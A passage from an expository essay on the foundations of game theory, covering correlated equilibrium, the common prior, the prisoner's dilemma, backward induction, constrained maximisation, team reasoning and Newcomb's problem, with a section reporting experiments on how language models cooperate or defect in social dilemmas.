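and the column player has to satisfy the same kind of condition. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent. In chicken, the mediator's scheme earns each player 5. The mixed Nash equilibrium earns them 4⅔ each, and tossing a coin to decide which of them will dare earns them 4.5. Correlation cannot produce cooperation in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, because a player told to cooperate would still do better by defecting.

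Aumann later derived correlated equilibrium without a mediator. Critics of equilibrium had argued that players should simply maximise expected payoff given their probabilities for the others' choices, and Aumann started from the same idea. In his model, each possible state of the world specifies everything that any player might be uncertain about, including every player's action. The players have a common prior over the states, and each then receives some private information. If, in every state, every player maximises her expected payoff given her information, the resulting distribution of actions is a correlated equilibrium.

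In the proof, each player's private information takes the place of the mediator's recommendation. Whenever a player's information leads her to yield, yielding is at least as good as daring, so it is at least as good on average over all such cases. The definition requires this for a player who knows only that her recommendation is to yield. The same argument applies to every action and every player, and the common prior ensures that they all average over the same distribution.

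### The common prior

Aumann says the common prior is the only part of his model that does not follow automatically from the Bayesian approach, in which people have degrees of belief and update them on evidence. He defends it by arguing that people can try to make unbiased estimates of probabilities, and ask experts for them, whereas nobody can have unbiased tastes. In his view, people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities.

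Without the common prior, the theorem allows almost anything. Aumann gives this example of a zero-sum game, showing only the row player's payoffs:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Top and Left are the best strategies by the usual reasoning for such games, and the row player then wins 1. Suppose that when the row player chooses Middle, he believes the column player will choose Centre with probability 2/3 and Right with probability 1/3, and that he reverses these probabilities when he chooses Bottom. He then expects to win 3, whereas he would expect only 2 from Top. The column player can hold the opposite beliefs and also expect to win 3. Each maximises expected payoff and can regard the other as rational, but they cannot both be right about who will win. In most games, beliefs of this kind are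 compatible with every outcome.

Aumann concludes that giving up the common prior hides the conflict of interest that game theorists want to study, and reports that economists seem to find the results of doing so "too inconclusive for practical use". This is a good reason for an economist to assume a common prior when building a model, but it doesn't show that rational players must share one. Savage's axioms apply to one person at a time and do not require two people to agree. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial and notes that Aumann's claim about Bayesian rationality depends on it.

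Aumann's argument about people with the same information is plausible, but no two players have had exactly the same experience. To apply it, we have to imagine an earlier stage when they had the same information, and assume they agreed then on how likely each was to yield or dare. That assumption may be reasonable for a roll of the dice, but it is harder to believe about two strangers whose expectations of each other come from lives with little in common.

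### Arguments for playing a Nash equilibrium

In 2000 the philosopher Mathias Risse examined six arguments that Nash equilibrium is rational advice for games played once. He concluded, in a passage Frahm quotes, that all of them "either fail entirely or have a very limited scope".

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument applies only to zero-sum games. Since the opponent is trying to win as much as possible at the player's expense, the player should choose the strategy whose worst result is best. If the opponent reasons in the same way, neither can gain by changing strategy. The advice is good for a cautious player, but following it against a predictable opponent can earn less than a best response would.

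A player can assign probabilities to a rational opponent's choice, just as a teacher can give odds on a pupil's answer to a sum, although the pupil reasons about it. This counts against another argument for equilibrium play, which is that a player has to rely on equilibrium because reasoning, not chance, determines her opponent's choice, so she cannot assign probabilities to it. Even if that argument were right, the drivers Ann and Bob would still not know which of their two equilibria to play.

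The argument from self-enforcing agreements assumes that players can talk beforehand but cannot bind themselves. Van Damme (1994), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, calls an outcome self-enforcing if no player has an incentive to deviate when it is recommended to all of them. Every outcome that meets this definition is a Nash equilibrium. Risse replied that players can have good reasons to keep other agreements too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example:

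| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
| **Second** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

Suppose both players agree to choose Second. Either could earn 4 instead of 3 by deviating alone, so the agreement is not an equilibrium. But if both deviate they earn nothing, whereas a player who keeps the agreement earns at least 2. Risse thinks this may be enough to make both players keep it.

The example is weaker than it seems for players who maximise expected payoff. If a player thinks the other will keep the agreement with probability p, keeping it is worth 2 + p and breaking it is worth 4p. Keeping it is better only if p is below 2/3, so she has a reason to keep it only if she seriously doubts that the other will. Risse's point about the limits of the argument is stronger, since many players never get the chance to make an agreement. Bernheim adds that a player might rationally break even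 an agreement on a Nash equilibrium if she expected the other to break it, although he thinks this improbable.

The argument from transparent reasons assumes that rational players can work out each other's reasoning. A lecturer at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings described, and then questioned, a version in which anyone can look up the strategy that game theory recommends to each player. Each recommendation must then be a best response to the others, so together they form a Nash equilibrium. One objection is that this assumes a single recommendation for each player. If a theory of rationality simply permits both heads and tails, the players cannot infer what the others will do.

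Pearce described a similar argument in which a player predicts her opponent by imagining herself in his place. H. J. Jacobsen formalised it in 1996. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his model leads each player to equilibrium beliefs, but two players may arrive at different equilibria. The philosopher Isaac Levi raised a deeper objection, arguing that nobody can predict their own choice while still deliberating about it. A player who imagines her opponent's reasoning has to do this, because she must predict her own choice as he would see it.

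Bernheim holds that a choice is rational if consistent beliefs can justify it at the time, even if another choice looks better afterwards. The argument from regret relies on the fact that, outside an equilibrium, at least one player will wish afterwards that she had chosen differently. But people can regret a rational choice, such as taking an umbrella on a day that turns out dry.

The last of the six arguments appeals to correlated equilibrium. Aumann's theorem is the most promising basis for this argument, but the theorem depends on the common prior and leads to a Nash equilibrium only if the players' information is suitably independent.

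In practice, convention often leads people to an equilibrium when these arguments do not. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate. According to Bernheim, New Yorkers tend to choose Grand Central Station and tourists the Empire State Building, so two people from the same group generally meet. If a New Yorker has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, neither place is the obvious choice. Habits like these come from shared experience, and whether learning can always produce such expectations is a separate question.

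### Whether Savage's theory fits games

Some critics argue that it is a mistake to apply Savage's theory to games at all. In that theory, an agent chooses between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state. The states are the possible facts that the agent is uncertain about. Mariotti (1995), in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality?*, proved that two of Savage's less controversial axioms, ordering and dominance, conflict with some elementary principles of game theory. Ordering requires an agent to rank all acts consistently, and dominance requires the agent to prefer an act that does better in every state. Mariotti attributes the conflict to the framework of states and acts itself.

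A small example, which is not Mariotti's own, shows how such a conflict can arise:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Down** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |

Up is better than Down for the row player whatever the column player does. A column player who knows this chooses Left, and the row player earns 4. Adding 2 to both of the row player's payoffs for Down raises them to 5 against Left and 2 against Right. Down is now better than Up in both columns, so the column player expects Down and chooses Right, and the row player earns only 2.

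If Left and Right are Savage's states, the improved Down is better than Up by dominance, because it pays 5 instead of 4 in one state and 2 instead of 1 in the other. But the row player would rather play the original game and choose Up, because improving one of her options can change what a rational opponent does. This can't happen in Savage's theory, in which the agent's beliefs about the states stay the same whichever acts she compares.

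The best reply is that the row player never has to choose between the original Up and the improved Down with the column player's behaviour held fixed. The original Up leads to 4 and the improved Down to 2, but in different games, against opponents who expect different things. In each game, the dominant action is the right choice. Aumann and Brandenburger also reject Savage's separation between the agent and the state, and include every player's action in the description of the state because "our world is shaped by what we do".

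This reply defends the rule of maximising expected payoff within a given game, but it weakens Savage's argument for it. Savage derived an agent's probabilities from her preferences among all possible acts, including imaginary ones. If changing her acts changes the game, those preferences may not reveal stable beliefs about the opponent. Game theorists then have to take the player's probabilities as given, as Kadane and Larkey do.

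Guilhem Lecouteux, in *Bayesian Game Theorists and Non-Bayesian Players* (2018), argues that Bayesian game theory assumes the equilibrium it claims to derive. His first reason is that common belief in rationality is equivalent to equilibrium play, so assuming one means assuming the other. His second is that the players' prior beliefs are a mathematical artefact rather than beliefs anyone holds. He concludes that the theory really describes players who are committed to playing an equilibrium.

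The claim of equivalence is less damaging than it sounds, because it depends on what counts as an equilibrium. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel show in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (1987) that common knowledge of rationality implies rationalisability, which is equivalent to what they call a posteriori equilibrium, where players need not have a common prior. Every action in matching pennies is rationalisable, so a posteriori equilibrium doesn't rule out any of them. If this is the equilibrium that Bayesian game theorists assume, their assumption is a weak one.

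The objection to priors is stronger. A prior in Aumann's model includes probabilities for the player's own choice, which she does not need to decide what to do. Aumann answers that the model describes the game from an outside observer's point of view. It treats a player's choice as uncertain because the other players do not know it, and she remains free to choose. This explains why a theorist would write down such a prior, but it does not show that the players have one. The 1995 paper's two-player theorem avoids the problem because it uses only the beliefs that the players hold when they choose. Aumann's derivation of correlated equilibrium is still open to the objection because it relies on a common prior. Without one, two players in a zero-sum game can each expect to win 3 from the other.

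## When individual maximisation leaves every player worse off

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in most games, a player doesn't have to predict what the other will do. Cooperation is a dominated strategy, so she only needs to know her own payoffs to see that defecting is best. Two players who reason this way earn 1 each, but would have earned 3 each by cooperating. Some philosophers conclude that a standard of rationality with this result is self-defeating.

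### The charge of self-defeat

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Flood and Dresher seem to have seen the game as a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. Nash commented on their draft that defecting may still be rational in a single round, even if sophisticated players do not defect throughout a hundred rounds.

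The encyclopedia also gives the example of Bill, who owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose, who owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each would rather have both caps than either one alone. Each is better off keeping their own cap whatever the other does, so they both keep their caps, although both would have preferred to swap.

Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, describes the charge that rational choice theory is self-defeating. The theory judges choices by how well they satisfy the chooser's preferences, yet people who follow it may satisfy their preferences less well than people who follow some "irrational" principle.

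A defender of the theory can answer that neither player chooses between 1 and 3. Rose decides only whether to hand over her own cap, and doing so makes her worse off whatever Bill does. Her loss comes from Bill's choice, and she would lose more by cooperating alone. The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted that pursuing self-interest can be collectively self-defeating in this way, but he did not think this refuted a theory about what is rational for one person. The charge therefore succeeds only if we should judge a standard for individuals by what happens when everyone follows it. The defence also assumes that Bill's choice is independent of Rose's, which she might doubt if he were an exact copy of her.

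### Whether payoffs include everything that matters

Many people think it can be reasonable to cooperate, perhaps because they care about the other player or would feel guilty about defecting. The economist Ken Binmore, like many game theorists, replies that the payoffs already include everything a player cares about. If Rose would feel guilty about keeping her cap, her payoff for keeping it is lower. If she prefers to cooperate once the payoffs include everything she cares about, she is not playing a prisoner's dilemma.

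We can test this reply by supposing that the numbers in the usual table are dollars, and that Ann values each dollar Bob receives as much as w dollars of her own:

| Ann's payoff | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| **Ann defects** | 5 | 1 + w |

If w is above 2/3, Ann does better by cooperating whatever Bob does. If w is between 1/4 and 2/3, she should defect against a cooperator but cooperate with a defector, because in the second case she gives up one dollar and Bob gains four. Defecting is always best for her only if w is below 1/4. Binmore is therefore right that an experimenter who pays people in dollars and sees them cooperate has not shown that they are irrational.

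But the reply can also make the theory impossible to refute. If economists infer people's payoffs from their choices, then anyone who cooperates was never in a prisoner's dilemma, and "rational players defect" is true by definition. That claim can't help someone decide what to do. If economists measure payoffs another way, such as by asking people how much they value each outcome, the claim can guide a choice, but it then depends on the further premise that the value of the outcomes is the only good reason for choosing.

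### A known last round

According to a well-known argument, repeating the game makes no difference if both players know which round is the last. A player who defects may suffer for it in later rounds, but no rounds follow round 100, so both defect then. Nothing they do in round 99 can change this, so they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so they earn 100 each instead of 300.

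People rarely play like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Howard Raiffa, another early student of the game, ran informal experiments in which neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects followed the argument. Nash thought people could not reason backwards through a hundred moves. In 1978, the economist Reinhard Selten examined a similar problem, in which a chain store can fight each new competitor at a loss to deter later ones. He accepted the logic of backward induction but, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, said he would not act on it and had met nobody who would.

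Binmore, Philip Reny and others have a more basic objection, which applies even to players who can reason perfectly. Sugden explains it with a short version of the centipede game. Player A can stop, or pay £1 so that the bank gives B £10. If A pays, B can stop, or pay £1 so that the bank gives A £10. If B pays, A can stop, or pay another £1 so that the bank gives B another £10.

| How the game ends | A's payoff | B's payoff |
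|---|---|---|
| A stops at once | 0 | 0 |
| B stops | −1 | 10 |
| A stops at his second move | 9 | 9 |
| Nobody stops | 8 | 19 |

At his second move, A would stop because he prefers 9 to 8. B expects this, so she would stop before then to get 10 instead of 9. A expects that, so he stops at once and both get nothing.

But A has to predict what B would do if he continued. This argument implies that a rational A never continues, so B would have seen him do something she thought irrational. She might decide that A is irrational and may continue again. If she thinks he will do so with probability p, continuing is worth 9(1 − p) + 19p = 9 + 10p to her, which is more than 10 if p is above 0.1. If A expects her to think this way, he should continue at the start. The conclusion therefore depends on what a rational player would believe about an irrational one, and Sugden argues that we cannot derive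 this from premises about rational players.

In 1995 Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality implies the result of backward induction in games where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. In his definition, a rational player would make the best choice at every position, including those that play never reaches. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends him by arguing that players cannot lose common knowledge, whereas the objection is about beliefs they might revise. Sugden had already argued that using knowledge instead of belief makes the problem worse. If B knows for certain that A will stop, there is no answer to what she would do if he continued, but A needs one to compare continuing with stopping. Aumann's theorem is correct, but its definition of rationality already specifies what players would do after a move they know will not happen.

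Bonanno (1991), in *The Logic of Rational Play in Games of Perfect Information*, examined how much can be derived without asking what would happen at such positions. He treated a strategy as an ordinary if-then statement, which is automatically true when play never reaches the position it describes. With a simple axiom of individual rationality, he derived the usual solution for games in which no player moves more than once along any path and no player is indifferent between two endings. The axiom does not, in general, solve games where a player moves twice, as A does here. These are also the games in which an early move can be evidence about how the same player will move later.

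The same problem arises in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ann thinks that Bob either always defects or cooperates until she defects. She could cooperate until the last round or until Bob defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. If Bob is the cooperative type, this plan earns her 302, while defecting throughout earns 104. If Bob always defects, the plan earns her 99 instead of 100. Cooperating at first is therefore the better plan if she gives the cooperative type a probability above 1/199, or about 0.5 per cent.

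Nash equilibrium also implies defection, without any of these assumptions about unreached positions. If an equilibrium included some cooperation, there would be a last round in which it could occur. A player who was going to cooperate in that round could instead defect from then on. She would gain at once and lose nothing later, because both players were already going to defect in the remaining rounds. So in every equilibrium, both players defect in every round. But this argument assumes that the players' beliefs about each other are correct, and Ann can be rational while giving the cooperative Bob a probability of 1 per cent.

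### Repetition without a known end

If there is always a chance of another round, backward induction has nowhere to start. Nash described a suitable strategy in his comments to Flood and Dresher: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. Suppose both players use this strategy, now often called "grim", with a discount factor of γ. Cooperating forever earns 3 per round, for a total of 3/(1 − γ). Defecting earns 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good if

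3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so γ must be at least 1/2. The same condition applies to a player who values all rounds equally if the game continues after each round with probability γ. The threat is credible because once both players expect permanent defection, neither can gain by cooperating alone.

Permanent punishment can support many other patterns of play. Suppose the row player always cooperates and the column player defects in every second round. The row player averages 1.5 per round, while the column player averages 4. This is a bad bargain for the row player, but it is better than the 1 per round she would earn once punishment began, so she would accept it if she were patient enough.

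The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it implies that every achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than 1 results from some equilibrium, if the players are patient enough. Both players always defecting is also an equilibrium. Repetition therefore makes cooperation consistent with maximising expected payoff, but not the only rational choice. Each player still has to predict which of many equilibria the other expects, as the two drivers did.

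### Constrained maximisation

In 1986 the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a rational person would be disposed to cooperate even in encounters that happen only once, provided that her partner had the same disposition. He called such a person a constrained maximiser, as opposed to a straightforward maximiser, who always defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates if she is reasonably sure that her partner is one too, and otherwise defects.

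Whether the disposition pays depends on how well people recognise it in each other. Suppose a share r of the population are constrained maximisers, and people meet at random. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. A straightforward maximiser manages to exploit a constrained one with probability q. In all other cases both players defect and earn 1. The expected payoffs are then:

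Constrained maximiser: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

Straightforward maximiser: 1 + 4rq

The constrained maximiser gains 2 each time she cooperates successfully and loses 1 each time someone exploits her. The straightforward maximiser gains 4 from each successful exploitation. Constrained maximisation therefore pays if

p/q > (1 + 3r)/2r

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than straightforward maximisers only if the probability that two of them cooperate when they meet (p) is more than 2.5 times the probability that one is exploited on meeting a straightforward maximiser (q). With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, constrained maximisers earn 1.7 on average and straightforward maximisers earn 1.4. If q rises to 0.4, constrained maximisers earn 1.6 and straightforward maximisers earn 1.8. Constrained maximisation is harder to sustain when few people adopt it. If only a tenth of the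 population do, p must be more than 6.5 times q.

The calculation takes the rest of the population as given. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, constrained maximisation does better if more than a fifth of the population practise it, and straightforward maximisation does better if fewer do. Both optimism and pessimism about other people can therefore be self-fulfilling, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gauthier gives no good reason to be optimistic. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improved the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, but concluded that the argument works only for one person joining a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are also choosing their dispositions, the newcomer has to predict their choices, and Gauthier's argument provides no method for doing so.

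It is also unclear why a constrained maximiser should still cooperate when the time comes to act. Sugden examines this using the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a day. Psychologists can reliably detect whether you intend to drink it. You receive the money before you have to drink, and you can keep it even if you change your mind.

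Sugden imagines two people receiving this offer. Rachael always chooses what will be best from that moment on. She knows that tomorrow she will have no reason to drink the toxin, so she cannot sincerely intend to, and she gets nothing. Irene thinks that having formed an intention is a good enough reason to carry it out, so she forms the intention, gets the money and drinks the toxin. Rachael calls Irene irrational, and Irene replies that Rachael's way of choosing left her without the money.

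Rachael could try to copy Irene because Irene's approach pays. But once the money was in her account, the same concern for her payoff would give her reason not to drink, and she can foresee this tonight. Parfit would advise her to convince herself, if she could, that acting on past intentions is rational, even though he thinks it is not. Gauthier and the philosopher Edward McClennen instead conclude from such cases that the usual idea of rationality is wrong. Sugden calls this a "curious stalemate", because Irene can follow the more profitable procedure only by rejecting the standard that judges procedures by their profit.

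An orthodox theorist might say that Irene prefers to keep her resolutions, so her payoffs should include this preference. Sugden objects that Irene prefers being ill *as a result of keeping a resolution*, not being ill in itself, and that this description refers to the choice that led to the illness. In Savage's theory, outcomes cannot depend on the choice problem in this way, so his axioms do not justify assigning a utility to this one. Including Ann's concern for Bob's dollars in her payoffs does not raise this problem.

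Gauthier's argument shows that a player can benefit from being someone who cooperates, but not that cooperating maximises her payoff when she finally chooses, since she would still get 5 by defecting against a partner who trusted her.

### Team reasoning

Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach proposed a different change to the theory. A team reasoner asks which combination of actions would be best for the group and then does her part in it. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperate if they reason as a team. Because they pursue the group's aim from the start, they do not have to develop a disposition that conflicts with their aims.

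The best case for team reasoning comes from a game without any conflict of interest. Two people in separate rooms each press a red or a white key. They win £10 each if both press red, £100 each if both press white, and nothing otherwise. Pressing white seems obviously right, but it maximises a player's expected winnings only if she thinks the other will press white with probability above 1/11. If each is convinced that the other will press red, both maximise their expected winnings by pressing red. Their interests are already identical, so the problem remains even if the payoffs include their concern for each other and everything else they care about.

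Sugden compares game theory to a book of authoritative advice. Advice addressed to each player separately can only be to press white if she expects the other player to, whereas advice addressed to the pair, as in a book on bridge for two partners, can simply be "press white". Gauthier disagreed that coordination needs a new kind of reasoning, and in 1975 he defended coordination as consistent with conventional individual rationality, as Sugden recounts in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*. Sugden also finds significant similarities between the theories of coordination that Gauthier had opposed and his later constrained maximisation.

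An obvious objection is that each player still needs a reason of her own to follow the team's advice, and she has one only if she expects the other player to follow it. Sugden answers that people who form a team may not need another reason. This is plausible for bridge partners, who win or lose together, but each prisoner would prefer to be the only one to confess. A theory of team reasoning has to explain why the prisoners should consider themselves a team.

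Team reasoning also requires a way to rank outcomes for the team. Both players prefer 3 each to 1 each, so the team can rank these outcomes without comparing one player's payoffs with the other's. Ranking 3 each against 5 for one and 0 for the other does require such a comparison, and the players' utilities alone don't provide one because the scale of each is arbitrary.

Suppose we allow the comparison and the team wants the largest total. Ann should then cooperate even if she is certain that Bob will defect, because this raises the total from 2 to 5, all of which goes to Bob. Bacharach's theory allows for the probability that some people do not identify with the group, but a member who aims at the total would still cooperate in this game. Sugden's later version requires Ann to have reason to believe that the others will do their part. This protects her, but she again has to predict what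 Bob will do.

### Experiments with language models

Researchers can now test these ideas on language models, which can play any game described to them in words. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other's prices. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. They told each model to maximise its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

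In the one-shot games, all the models except GPT-4o nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it cooperated only about 20 per cent of the time. Earlier researchers had found that reasoning models were less cooperative, but in these experiments the newer models without reasoning defected too.

Tewolde and colleagues then compared four remedies. In the first, the models repeated the game with the same partner, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time. In the second, they changed partners every round and saw each new partner's history. In the other two, the models designed and voted on a mediator or a contract. A mediator might cooperate for both players if both hand over their decisions, and defect for a player who hands over alone. Handing over is then never worse than defecting. A contract might require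 a lone defector to pay the cooperator 3. With the payoffs used here, the defector would then keep 2 and the cooperator would receive 3, so cooperating would be best whatever the other player did.

The table gives average results for all four games, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common.

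| | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **One-shot game** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Same partner repeatedly** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **New partners, with their history** | 0.32 | not calculated |
| **New partners, with their past partners' history too** | 0.23 | not calculated |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

These results fit the orthodox view that the game itself causes mutual defection. The models had the same instructions throughout, and selection for high payoffs reduced cooperation in the one-shot games but increased it under the remedies. Theory alone would not have predicted the large differences between the remedies, however, because Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four and that universal defection remains one as well. When partners changed, the models cooperated less with a partner who had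 just cooperated than with one who had no history, which is the opposite of rewarding a good reputation.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports much more cooperation. In one of its games, two Gemini agents bid for shares of a resource. At the Nash equilibrium each bids 0.5 and earns 0.5, but if both bid 0.1 they earn 0.9 each. Agents told to maximise only their payoff in the current round moved to the equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total over ten rounds lowered their bids together and came close to the best joint outcome.

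This does not contradict *CoopEval*, since repetition increased cooperation there too. Besides lengthening the game, the ten-round instructions explained that low bids would benefit everyone, and advised the agent to signal cooperation, match low bids and punish exploitation. In a second game, Yao and colleagues told agents to maximise their total over several rounds but did not give them this advice. The agents changed their actions only slowly, and the results depended on their random first moves.

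Yao and colleagues attribute the cooperation largely to a concern for fairness, which they found in the agents' written reasoning. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the agents were self-interested but expected cooperation to last until near the end. In the second game, two firms choose how much to produce. The agents began at the equilibrium quantity of 5 and reached the cooperative quantity of 3.75 by the fifth round. Near the end, one agent raised its quantity to 4.5, and in the final round it chose its exact best response of 5.25. A concern for fairness would not normally disappear in the last round, though a self-interested player using backward induction would have defected from the start.

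Seeing an agent cooperate does not show why it cooperates. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, designed a game to separate some of the possible reasons. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool does not reach 120, they all lose their remaining units with probability p. For players who care only about average payoffs, the best plan for the group is to contribute nothing if p is below 1/2, and 20 units each (or any other split of the 120) if it is above. When p is zero, contributing only lowers a player's own payoff.

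The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models. Four of the five contributed even when p was zero, where neither caution nor concern for the others could justify it. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an average of 20.9 units. The basic instructions gave the players no goal. When Huynh and colleagues used more neutral wording and added that only the player's own final payoff mattered, Claude's average fell to 0.3, but Grok 4.20's barely changed, at 36.7. Three of the models could usually identify which of two plans paid more at a given level of risk, yet they contributed about the same amount at low and high risk. Their cooperation looks more like a habit of contributing a fair share than a choice based on payoffs.

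Even a complete explanation of an agent's behaviour would not show that it was rational. A model that defects after someone tells it to maximise its own points has followed the instruction, but this is not evidence that maximising is the right standard, just as Raiffa's cooperative subjects did not refute backward induction. Nor can we simply call the most successful behaviour rational. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents copied models that earned more. When all six members of a population played together, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed less than its partners. At a risk of 0.9, groups formed by copying reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent if the model was chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, and that model almost always contributed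 exactly its fair share.

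## When one player's choice is evidence about another's

The usual argument for defecting in a one-round prisoner's dilemma treats the players' choices as independent. Suppose instead that Ann is playing against an exact copy of herself. The copy will almost certainly do what she does, so she can expect about 3 if she cooperates and about 1 if she defects. But she can't influence the copy, and whatever it does, she earns more by defecting. Telling Ann to maximise her expected payoff does not settle what she should do, because she can calculate that payoff in two ways.

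### The prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem

Philosophers know this ambiguity from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. You may take both a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, or only the opaque box. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. People who take only the opaque box nearly always get the million, while people who take both nearly always get just $1,000. Yet whether or not the million is there, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one.

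David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) argues that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. In Lewis's version, the prisoners, Ann and Bob, can each take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. Ann can have $1,000 for certain, and she may also get $1 million, but she can't affect whether she does. This is Newcomb's problem, except that her million depends on Bob's choice instead of a prediction of her own choice.

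Lewis removes this difference in steps. The prediction need not come before Ann's choice, as long as her choice doesn't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, if the million depends on a process whose result could have served as one. A good way to predict Ann's choice would be to put a replica of her in the same situation and see what it does. The replica need not be perfect, and the easiest imperfect replica to find is another person facing the same choice, such as Bob.

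Bob does not have to be a good replica either. If Ann values money in proportion to its amount, the two calculations disagree whenever she thinks the probability that Bob will match her choice, averaged over her two options, is above 0.5005. This threshold is so low because the thousand is tiny compared with the million.

Some philosophers reject the argument, including Woodward (2006) in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*. One reason for doubt is that Newcomb's story includes a reliable predictor, while the usual story about the prisoners includes nothing about how alike they are. The argument therefore applies only to prisoners who have some reason to expect their choices to match, but for them the dilemma is still a Newcomb problem.

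### Two ways to calculate an expected payoff

Write u(a, b) for Ann's payoff if she chooses a and the other player chooses b. Her evidential expected payoff weights each outcome by how likely the other player's choice is, given that she makes hers:

E(a) = Σ_b P(b | a) × u(a, b)

Her causal expected payoff depends only on what her action brings about. Since she can't affect the other player's choice, she uses the same probabilities for both of her actions:

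C(a) = Σ_b P(b) × u(a, b)

In most decisions the formulas agree, because the choice carries no information about anything it does not affect. With a twin they come apart. Suppose Ann thinks her twin will make the same choice as she does with probability q, whichever choice that is. With the usual payoffs, her evidential expected payoffs are:

Cooperate: q × 3 + (1 − q) × 0 = 3q

Defect: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5 − 4q

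Cooperating is better if q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. If q is 0.9, for example, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4.

For the causal calculation, let p be the probability that the twin cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. Defecting is worth 1 + p more, so it is better for every value of p. Ann may find it hard to settle on a value of p, since the more she leans towards defecting, the more she should expect her twin to defect. As she does so, her estimate of the value of defecting falls from nearly 5 towards 1, but her estimate for cooperating also falls, from nearly 3 towards 0, so she still prefers to defect.

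### The case for each calculation

Evidential decision theorists, who use conditional probabilities, can defend cooperation by pointing to the results. If many pairs of twins play and their choices match 90 per cent of the time, cooperators earn about 2.7 on average and defectors about 1.4, so it seems odd to call the defectors better maximisers.

Causal decision theorists reply that the cooperators were lucky to have partners who cooperated. They say each cooperator would have earned more by defecting, since the partner would have made the same choice either way. Lewis holds that defecting is rational however alike the players are, and however certain they are that they will decide alike, because each will be "ratted on or not regardless" of what he does.

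They also argue that evidential reasoning confuses getting good news with making good things happen. Suppose a gene causes both a liking for cigarettes and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Quitting would then not improve a smoker's health, even if non-smokers live longer on average. An evidential theorist can answer that the smoker already knows she likes cigarettes, so she learns nothing more about her genes from her decision. This answer works for the smoker, but it doesn't settle the disagreement about twins. Ann may know all her desires and still not know what she will decide until she has finished thinking. Her twin is going through the same thoughts, so Ann's decision is still evidence about her twin's.

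Leslie (1991) imagines a universe in two matching halves, so that his double throws a stone whenever he does. He can get a bird killed in the other half by making the right throw in his own. He calls this "quasi-causing" the other throw, and thinks it is as good as causing it for getting things done. His case is strongest when Ann plays a perfect copy of herself, because she cannot then defect while her copy cooperates, which is the outcome that tempts her to defect. That outcome is possible with a partner who matches her 80 per cent of the time, so the case is weaker there.

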